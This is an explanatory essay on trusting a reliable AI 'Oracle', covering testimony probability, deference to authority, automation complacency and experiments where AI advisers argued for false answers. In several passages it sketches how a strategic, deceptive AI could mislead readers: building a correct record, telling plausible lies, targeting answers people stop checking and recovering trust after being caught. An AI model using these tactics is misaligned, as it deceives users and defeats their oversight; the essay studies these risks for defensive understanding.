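When a source that is right 99 times in 100 says "yes" to a claim like this, it is wrong about ten times out of eleven. If the source is right 99.99% of the time, its "yes" is right about ten times out of eleven, so it is rational to accept the claim even though it is as strange as before. In general, a "yes" is more likely right than wrong when the claim's initial probability is greater than the source's error rate. Each time an Oracle cuts its error rate by a factor of ten, its readers can reasonably believe claims that are ten times less likely.

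Hume said something close to this in his general maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. Earman argues that the maxim, stated precisely, is almost empty, since it requires only that the testimony make the event more probable than not. That may be a fair verdict on Hume's originality, but a reader who knows a source's error rate can use the maxim to work out how improbable a claim she can accept from that source.

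The reader has to choose the error rate carefully. After 300 correct answers, the "yes" is 9% likely to be right if she uses the rule of three's upper limit of 1%, 23% if she uses the best guess of 1 in 302, and 38% if she uses 1 in 602. The upper limit can be a dangerous choice if the strange claim is that her building is about to collapse, because it makes her less inclined to leave. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper limits this way in later decisions.

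Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume's, objected that people believe very improbable things on slight testimony every day. In an 1814 essay that Earman also reprints, Laplace showed that whether an improbable report is believable depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. In one of his cases, someone draws a number from an urn that holds 1,000 different numbers, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. The chance of drawing 79 was only 1 in 1,000, but the report is 90% likely to be true, because a liar with no preference would probably have named a different false number. In another case, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces white. This report is less than 1% likely to be true, because almost every draw is black and a witness lying about a black ball can only say "white".

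An Oracle's answers can resemble either case. Before it gives a reader a ten-digit telephone number, any particular number is very unlikely to be the right one. Yet she can believe the answer about as firmly as she believes that the Oracle is reliable, because a mistake would be very unlikely to produce that exact number. A "yes" to a strange question doesn't give her this reassurance, because a mistake could easily produce a "yes".

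Laplace then gave the witness a motive. If the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one of every nine lies, the report that 79 came up is only 7.5% likely to be true, down from 90%, although the witness lies no more often than before. A strategic Oracle that wants the reader to call a particular telephone number is in the same position as that witness, so the length of the number no longer protects the reader.

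This kind of suspicion can outweigh even an excellent record. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the 99.99% reliable Oracle is strategic and wants her to believe this particular claim, whether or not it is true. If she gave the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand, the Oracle's "yes" raises that to only about 2%, compared with 91% if she had no such suspicion. But if she gave it a 50% chance, the same "yes" still raises that to 95%. Her suspicion protects her well against lies she finds unlikely, but hardly at all against plausible ones. A strategic answerer would therefore do best to tell readers something they already half believe, much as Garbo warned of an attack on Calais that Hitler already expected.

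### Deferring to an authority or weighing its word

A reader who knows how reliable an Oracle is must still decide what to do with her own reasons when they conflict with its answer. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that she should set them aside. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out this view at length and rejects it. According to Zagzebski, an authority's word gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the subject. Zagzebski compares this person to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and afraid of a fine, but if she accepts the law's authority, she doesn't consider either in deciding to stop.

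The main argument for this position, which Lackey calls the Track Record Argument, comes from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do. If I weigh its word against my own view, I will sometimes overrule it, and in those cases I will make mistakes at my own higher rate. I can do as well as the authority only by always deferring. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern and choose green on 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

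The argument is strong against a reader who trusts her own judgement too much. Suppose an Oracle gets 98 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and she overrules the five answers that look worst to her. She does remarkably well and catches both of its errors, but she also rejects three correct answers, so she ends up with three mistakes instead of the two she would have made by always deferring.

One of Lackey's replies is that a person can follow an authority every time without discarding her own reasons, if she gives its word enough weight to outweigh them. Another is that some policies do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when its answer is highly doubtful. The example above shows how narrow that exception has to be on yes-or-no questions, since overruling the Oracle reduces the reader's mistakes only if she is right more than half the time she does it.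 But this counts all mistakes as equal. If one of the two errors she caught would have ruined her, catching it was worth rejecting three correct answers. A strategic Oracle would put its worst errors on the most important questions, whereas she has no special reason to expect that pattern from an Oracle that errs by accident.

Outrageous advice is the hardest case for Zagzebski. *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of trusted experts who forecast a rain of millstones. The forecast itself seems an excellent reason to doubt them. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can refuse because he is surer that he shouldn't take the pills than that the doctor is an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can reach this conclusion only by comparing the advice with what he already knows, which is the weighing that Zagzebski rules out.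 Zagzebski's reply also doesn't help people whose community has taught them to find outrageous claims normal. And a competent deceiver would avoid absurd advice and prescribe a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

Lackey points to another problem with deferring to an authority. Someone who has relied on one for years has had no need to look for other evidence or hear opposing views, so if she later loses faith in it, she has little else to rely on. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey later argued that neither the original view nor its newer versions can handle experts who prey on the people who trust them. Raz's argument depends on the authority's past error rate continuing, but that rate doesn't reveal whether an expert has been waiting for the right victim.

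Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers, as a jury treats expert witnesses. Their word is evidence to weigh with everything else, and they should be able to explain it and answer challenges. She adds that people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains more clearly, listens better or has a more open mind. This last suggestion is a weak guard against deception, because a good con artist also explains clearly and listens well, and a capable Oracle could do the same. Asking for reasons is more useful, because the reader may be able to test some of them herself. If an Oracle says that a bridge is safe because it passed an inspection in March, she can ask the engineers what they have found since.

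## Do people stop checking a machine that has always been right?

A reader who could test an Oracle's reasons may not bother if the Oracle has never been wrong. Psychologists were studying how well people supervise machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in flight simulators. They have good evidence that people watch a dependable machine poorly, but less evidence that its record is the cause, because boredom, competing tasks and a general faith in computers can have the same effect.

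### Two hours in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, each person steered and managed the fuel while a computer monitored the engine gauges. The computer was supposed to correct any gauge that drifted out of range, but it sometimes missed one, and the person then had to notice and press a key. The computer caught a constant share of faults for some people, while for others it alternated between a high share and a low one every ten minutes.

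*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had earlier described an experiment of this design with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The better version of the computer caught 14 of them and the worse version caught nine, leaving the rest to the person. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the fault disappeared after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed it, so a person could miss one and never find out. The researchers told participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

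After 40 minutes, people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the consistent computer caught far fewer, although the two groups had been equally good at watching the gauges without automation. After 100 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete breakdown. The people who had used the consistent computer improved, but they still did worse than the others.

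Among people with a consistent computer, those whose computer missed 44% of faults supervised it about as badly as those whose computer missed 12.5%, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a good record makes people careless. These subgroups had only about six people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. But on these figures, the computer's consistency mattered more than its accuracy. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same way reinforces the view. An Oracle that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so it might make people at least as complacent. The researchers expected complacency to be a problem even with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they didn't test any that reliable.

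### One failure after a long good run

A computer that misses two faults every ten minutes is unreliable by the standards of a real cockpit. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had to fly were worse at catching this failure than at catching engine faults when they had no automation. More of them caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

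We would expect that decline if every uneventful minute added to the machine's record. But the same decline appeared in people doing a simple watching task, and it didn't appear in people who had only the simulator's gauges to watch. So some of it may be the ordinary difficulty of staying alert for something that hardly ever happens.

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, ran two further flight-simulator studies, one of which tested whether people would catch a single failure over three sessions. People trusted more reliable systems more and monitored them less well. With highly reliable systems, their monitoring kept getting worse as they gained experience. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) published the work as a journal article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, and concluded that realistic levels of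 reliability severely impaired monitoring. The effect was worse when the displays took more thought to interpret.

These studies come closer to showing that a good record raises trust and that trust reduces checking. But the link between trust and less checking is only a correlation. A reliable machine could raise people's trust and, separately, make them less attentive because it rarely fails. According to slides on trust in automation from the National Academies, the correlation between trusting a machine and depending on it is often low, so people's stated trust is a poor guide to what they do.

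Bailey found that the level of reliability mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues did not, perhaps because both computers in their study failed often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand. Reliability probably makes people less watchful, but a machine doesn't need an excellent record to have this effect.

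In all of these experiments, the machine failed by staying silent. A misleading Oracle would instead give a wrong answer, which seems to do more damage. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, asked people to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had a decision aid that was right for several trials in a row, then unexpectedly gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy far more than the missing one, which made people slower and only somewhat less accurate. A wrong answer doesn't force people to work the problem out themselves, as a missing one does.

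Of the automation experiments here, this one is closest to the case of an Oracle that lies after a run of honest answers. However, everyone who had the aid saw the run of correct diagnoses first, and the comparison group had no aid, so we can't tell how people would have treated the same wrong diagnosis if it had come first. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compares good automation to a tall tree, which does more damage when it falls. These results fit that comparison, but the experiment didn't vary how good the automation was.

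### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives the best-known explanation. People have limited attention, and a task that a machine usually handles is the easiest one to neglect. Complacency therefore appears when other work competes for attention. The 1993 experiments support this well. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, and the computer's consistency made no difference.

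Automation bias includes errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and errors of commission, where a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. In either case, the person may never look at the evidence against the machine, or may look at it without thinking much about it. Looking without thinking matters more for an Oracle's readers, because they can have a document that contradicts the Oracle open in front of them and still be unaffected by it.

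Even professionals can miss serious problems when an AI fails to flag them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader detected 39% when using the AI and 71% without it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in a clinic. But the result suggests that readers took the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong.

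Expertise and training offer limited protection. According to the 2010 review, complacency and automation bias affect both experts and beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and automation bias persists despite training and instructions and occurs in teams as well as individuals. Sánchez reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Doctors who received a language model's suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't make the doctors immune. Practice with a machine's actual failures may work better than a course.

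If the attention account is right, a good record is harmful mainly because people use it to decide which task to neglect. Someone with plenty of time might check an Oracle's 301st answer as carefully as its first, but people often ask an Oracle because they are short of time.

### Ten correct mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice after a short run of correct advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what care a patient needs next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

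The radiologists did badly on those 12. The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
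| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists got two or three of the 12 mammograms with false suggestions right, and very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got five or six. Experience made the most difference when the false suggestion made the mammogram look more worrying than it was. On the researchers' measure of how strongly such suggestions swayed people, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 and the very experienced group 1.2.

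The experiment shows that skilled people will follow a wrong suggestion that they could have rejected by looking at the image. But it can't show that the ten correct suggestions caused this, because every radiologist saw them. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some radiologists a first set that included errors, or no first set. The radiologists may have followed the wrong suggestions because they already believed that medical AI is accurate, or because they found some of the images hard to rate and accepted whatever help they had.

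The figures also compare wrong suggestions only with right ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of such images correctly on their own, for example, the right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones took away about 40. The true split could be quite different.

Sánchez adds that an AI with 12 errors in 40 cases is far worse than the systems hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. These differences could skew the result in either direction. Radiologists who spotted several errors would have had good reason to stop trusting the system, and a more accurate system would not have given them that reason. But they might have been more careful with real patients. The radiologists also read faster as the session went on, according to RSNA. They may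 have been checking less, or just getting used to the software.

The effect also occurs with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent whichever source was named. This suggests that at least some of what psychologists call automation bias is a general tendency to take advice when the right answer is uncertain.

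### From a gauge to an argument

The simulator experiments are weaker evidence about Oracles than the experiments with wrong diagnoses and ratings. A pilot's usual mistake is failing to look at the gauge. Someone who has asked an Oracle a question is presumably reading the answer, so her mistake would be to read it without testing it. People in the diagnosis and rating experiments were in a similar position, because they had the machine's conclusion in front of them and had to decide whether to accept it.

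The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on AI risks, concludes that automation bias has persisted with new AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort result fits the attention account. The result about favourable views concerns attitudes to AI in general, which people can pick up from friends or the news without seeing a system's record.

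Checking an argued answer usually takes more work than reading a dial. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped doctors with some tasks more than others. A doctor can easily check a spot that an AI has marked on a scan, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. By contrast, 50 doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

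The GPT-4 trial also suggests that people don't always defer to a capable machine. The doctors would have scored much higher if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The researchers suggested that some doctors may have used it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation. With only six cases, the doctors also had little chance to learn how good it was. A long record of correct answers might have made them follow it more, which would have raised their scores in this trial.

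*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that people are especially likely to become complacent about a reliable system when it doesn't explain what it does. That would make an Oracle, which can explain its answers, safer than a gauge, which can't. But *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, and that the models sound equally assured in every field, including those where the user can't check them. Both effects are plausible, because an explanation gives readers who know the subject something to test but may only reassure those who don't. A strategic answerer would write its explanations for readers who don't know the subject.

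The clearest sign that correct results make people check less comes from people supervising AI agents on coding tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes visible failures from silent defects, which leave the agent's work looking fine. People caught more silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly between the failure and the defect. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, suspected a trap and checked the next round more thoroughly.

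That result covers a very short record, in which people lost the extra caution they had just gained from a failure. It doesn't show how careful they would be after a thousand correct results, but it suggests that one good result is enough for caution to start falling. An agent that errs by accident will keep producing visible failures, which restore some of its users' caution. A strategic answerer would avoid visible failures, and if a reader caught it in an error, it could give her a few correct answers before misleading her again.

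### Is it a mistake to check less?

To call someone complacent, researchers need some idea of how often that person should check. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking, a reader should check when

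*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches nine errors in ten, and a wrong answer would set the reader back ten hours. Checking saves her time on average if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 108. If she starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, as in the first method for estimating the risk after 300 correct answers, her estimate falls to that level after 106 correct answers in a row to similar questions, and she can stop checking. If a wrong answer would set her back 1,000 hours instead, she should keep checking until she has seen nearly 11,000 correct answers in a row.

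So a good record is a sound reason for checking routine answers less, but a much weaker one for checking important answers less. *Royal Majesty*'s crew had an excellent reason to look at another instrument from time to time, however well the navigation system had worked, because looking took little effort and a grounding could do serious damage.

People do seem to save attention in roughly this way. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that they often rely on a flawed aid to free attention for other tasks, but also that they often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, so they don't always trust machines too much. The simulator experiments may also make people look more careless than they were. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so anyone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions.

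But economizing on attention can't explain all of the neglect in that experiment. People with the alternating computer caught many more failures and did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the others could apparently have watched the gauges better without neglecting their other tasks. People whose computer missed seven faults in 16 also had far more reason to watch it than those whose computer missed two, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Both groups seem to have settled into a habit instead of adjusting to the failure rate.

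The formula also leaves out two benefits of checking. First, checking keeps the record up to date. A reader who stops after 106 correct answers won't find out if the Oracle gets worse. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors couldn't work out its overall accuracy because they had seen its alerts one patient at a time.

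Checking may also preserve the skill it requires. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell to 22.4%. The study only compared the two periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, a reader who has relied on an Oracle for years might also check its answers poorly when she decides to.

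Finally, the formula assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on whether the reader checks. This may be roughly true of an Oracle that errs by accident, and she can then learn something from her 106 checks about the similar answers she leaves unchecked. But a strategic answerer could notice which answers she no longer questions and mislead her only on those, even though checking them had never been worth the five minutes it took.

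## Does a run of correct answers make a false one more persuasive?

The mammogram experiment lacked the comparison needed to show whether the ten correct suggestions caused the mistakes that followed. Jones and colleagues made that comparison by randomly giving people an adviser that had been right every time, half the time or never, then having it argue against one of their answers. A perfect record made false answers more persuasive, but only when people had outside confirmation that the adviser had been right.

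### Four conversations, then a fifth

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and students in a trial run averaged 47% correct, slightly worse than guessing.

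Each participant then exchanged text messages with an adviser about five of the questions. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for, allowed it to lie and told it to build rapport. The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment. Participants then answered the question again. The researchers counted the adviser as successful if the participant chose the answer it had argued for.

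The adviser built its record in the first four conversations, arguing for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. The participant had felt sure of her original answers to these four questions, but two were wrong. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with two of her answers and disagreed with two, so a better record didn't mean more agreement. An adviser with a perfect record therefore contradicted her twice on things she firmly believed, and was right both times. Four such answers probably build more trust than four routine correct ones.

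In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The instructions warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct.

The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the third experiment that answer was always false, and in the others it was false about half the time.

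| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Average confidence in own answer | Record: all four right | Record: two right | Record: none right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
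| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

### With and without feedback

The first experiment had 123 students, who all got feedback. They felt unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser's record made a large difference to whether they changed their minds. When the adviser argued for a false answer, it convinced 23 of 24 students (96%) if its record was perfect and 71% if its record was mixed.

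People who are unsure might change their answers anyway, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have done so by chance. Even so, 61% is surprisingly high for an adviser that had been wrong all four times. When a question has only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer, but most people didn't do this. They rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards, so they relied on it much more than their stated trust would suggest.

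The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students but without feedback, and the effect of the record disappeared. An adviser that had always been wrong succeeded with 89% of people, and one that had always been right succeeded with 90%.

In the first four conversations, where the students felt sure of their answers, an adviser that contradicted them with a false answer persuaded them much less often than one that contradicted them with a true one. They also estimated afterwards that the adviser with the perfect record had said fewer incorrect things. But rejecting several of an adviser's answers didn't make them any warier of its next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own view but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

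If that is right, readers may need someone else to tell them that an Oracle was wrong before they count the error against it. This would help an Oracle that misleads people on subjects where nobody announces the right answer, and would limit how much an honest Oracle could gain from good answers on those subjects.

### Against a confident belief

The first two experiments took place at different times, and both used a final question on which people were easy to sway. The third experiment fixed both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer.

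With feedback, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of a correct belief that they had held with 95% confidence on average. An adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Each student had also just learned that two of her other confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right about both. She therefore had good reason to think that the adviser was more likely to be right, even when she felt almost certain of her own answer. She couldn't have known that the researchers had picked a question she had answered correctly.

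Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer, with no conversation or argument. These hints persuaded far fewer students than conversations did, but the adviser's record still mattered when there was feedback. 25% of students followed a false hint after four correct ones, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. A perfect record multiplied the odds of success by about five for hints and about eight for conversations, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two effects differed.

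Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people may simply learn how well an adviser's answers predict the truth, much as they might learn to rely on a barometer. Conversation then makes the adviser more persuasive still. On this account, restricting an Oracle to bare answers would make it less persuasive, but even without rapport, readers who had seen it proved right would be more likely to believe its false answers than readers who had seen it proved wrong.

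### Why human advisers gained less

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, paired some of them and had one person in each pair play the adviser. Others talked to GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback, and their adviser had been right in either two or all four of the earlier conversations.

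A perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 55% to 90%. It raised the human advisers' rate only from 45% to 51%, an increase that could be due to chance. The barometer account doesn't predict a larger increase for the AI, because human advisers with perfect records had been right just as often.

One possible explanation is that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, so they infer more from a machine's past answers. Another is that the human advisers explained their answers badly. The researchers assigned them positions at random, and in nearly half the conversations the advisers had to argue against their original answer. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears a correct answer defended with false claims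 might think the adviser was right by luck.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that people give an AI more credit for its record than they would give a human expert, who would choose her own answers and know why they were right. The experiment does suggest that a record adds more to an adviser's persuasiveness when the adviser can also give convincing reasons, as an advanced Oracle presumably could.

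### Is trust gained, or only lost?

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they see errors. They had expected people to start out wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

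But that comparison made an increase hard to detect. In the first conversation, the adviser in the perfect-record group always defended the truth, which is usually easier than defending a falsehood. In the fifth, it defended a falsehood about half the time. So Jones and colleagues added a comparison they hadn't planned. As a baseline, they used the first conversations in the mixed-record group, where the adviser was randomly assigned true or false answers. On this comparison, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%.

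The evidence for this increase is fairly weak. The increase was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041), and it was not significant when the researchers used everyone's first conversation and adjusted for whether the adviser was right (*p* = 0.098). If the increase is real, though, it is large. A perfect record would have reduced the share of people who held out against the AI from 26% to 10%.

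The third experiment also suggests that trust can rise. Among people who got no feedback, and so couldn't confirm the adviser's record, about 44% gave up their correct belief. The rate was 67% among people who learned that the adviser had always been right and 21% among those who learned it had always been wrong. It therefore rose about as much after a good record as it fell after a bad one. The planned tests compared good records with bad ones, so this is only an inference from the results. Feedback also showed people that they had made confident mistakes, which may have made them more willing to give way whatever the adviser's record.

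These results may differ because people resisted the AI to different degrees to begin with. About nine in ten people who were unsure of their own answer accepted the AI's without any confirmed record, so a good record could add very little. More than half held out when the AI contradicted their most confident belief, which left more people whom a good record could persuade.

Trust that starts high should also fall faster than it rises, even in someone who reasons perfectly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how a person should revise her estimate of an AI's accuracy:

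new estimate = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is her first estimate, *S* is the number of past answers she treats it as worth, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers she has seen since. Suppose she starts at 80% and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers. Four correct answers raise it to 86%, while four wrong ones lower it to 57%. In an experiment with four answers, her trust would appear to fall more easily than it rises.

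A longer record would change that. Suppose the AI contradicts her on a question with two options, and she is 95% sure of her own answer. She should accept the AI's answer once she thinks it is right more than 95% of the time, which on these assumptions takes 31 correct answers in a row. After 300, her estimate would have risen from 80% to 99.4%, so she would expect an error about once in 155 answers instead of once in five.

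Real people revise their estimates less smoothly. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment, first reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the task. After each answer, people learned whether it was correct and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, they left their estimate unchanged.

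Whether people changed their estimate depended on how far the outcome was from what they expected. For someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, an error is more surprising than a correct answer. This could help explain why Jones and colleagues saw trust fall more clearly than it rose. But someone whose estimate stays the same may still have learned something. By the formula, one correct answer should raise an estimate of 80% to only about 82%, and people may not bother to report such a small change.

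### Mistakes and lies

The advisers that gave wrong answers in these experiments did so deliberately, on the researchers' instructions. After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked people how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. Whatever the adviser's record, the two ratings were almost the same as each other. For the adviser that was always wrong, they were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

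So people who had caught the adviser giving wrong answers couldn't tell whether it was incompetent or deceptive. Jones and colleagues worry that users could think an AI working against them is making honest mistakes, and respond with too little caution. Benabou and Laroque's dishonest guru relies on the same confusion, but the guru is wrong only some of the time, while this adviser had been wrong in all four conversations that built its record.

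However, a rating of 5.9 out of 7 suggests that people strongly suspected deception, as well as error, and most of them still adopted the adviser's final answer. Nobody had told them that the adviser might have a motive, and the questions about balloons and coin tosses gave it no obvious reason to lie. Readers might be more suspicious of an Oracle that recommended its owner's products.

The false answers were also nearly as persuasive as the true ones when people were unsure. Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations in which the adviser's record didn't determine whether it was telling the truth. They estimated that arguing for the truth raised the adviser's success by only about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but by about 17 points among people who had been 90% confident. The difference was larger in the second group mainly because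 people who were confident and right were harder to mislead.

This protection applies to few answers, because people were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of them. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly at first, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade in the three experiments that measured this trait.

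### What four answers can't show

The experiments don't show how a long record would affect people. All five conversations took place in one session, while someone who uses an AI at work might see hundreds of its answers over a year. Four correct answers to questions with two options are also weak evidence of knowledge, since random guessing would get all four right one time in 16. If people respond this strongly to four correct answers, they may respond more strongly to hundreds. But they might also learn which kinds of question the AI gets wrong, which nobody could do in four conversations.

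The participants had little reason to be careful, because they earned nothing extra for correct answers and a mistake about sourdough starter would harm nobody. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used older adults and also found a strong effect of the AI's record, but everyone in it got feedback, so we don't know whether the effect would have disappeared without it.

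The adviser with the mixed record was right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing. The rise from 55% to 90% therefore shows the effect of a perfect record compared with a useless one, whereas a typical user is more likely to be comparing a very good assistant with a fairly good one.

The experiments may understate the danger in one respect. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend, especially when the participant pushed back. When it did, it almost always failed to persuade. It abandoned the false answer most often in the third experiment, where the final answer was always false. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, and an Oracle that misled people for its own purposes would presumably be just as persistent.

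### Longer records and published scores

Some earlier experiments used longer records, but with simpler systems that made predictions without arguing for them. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw a computer model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 of the 40 predictions, they learned how many they and the model had got right so far.

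In one of these experiments, with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right. Everyone then saw the same second 20 predictions, a fifth of which were wrong. People followed these more often if the model had done better on the first 20, and since the predictions were identical, the record must have caused the difference. But Yin and colleagues' measure combines right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how much harder the wrong ones became to resist.

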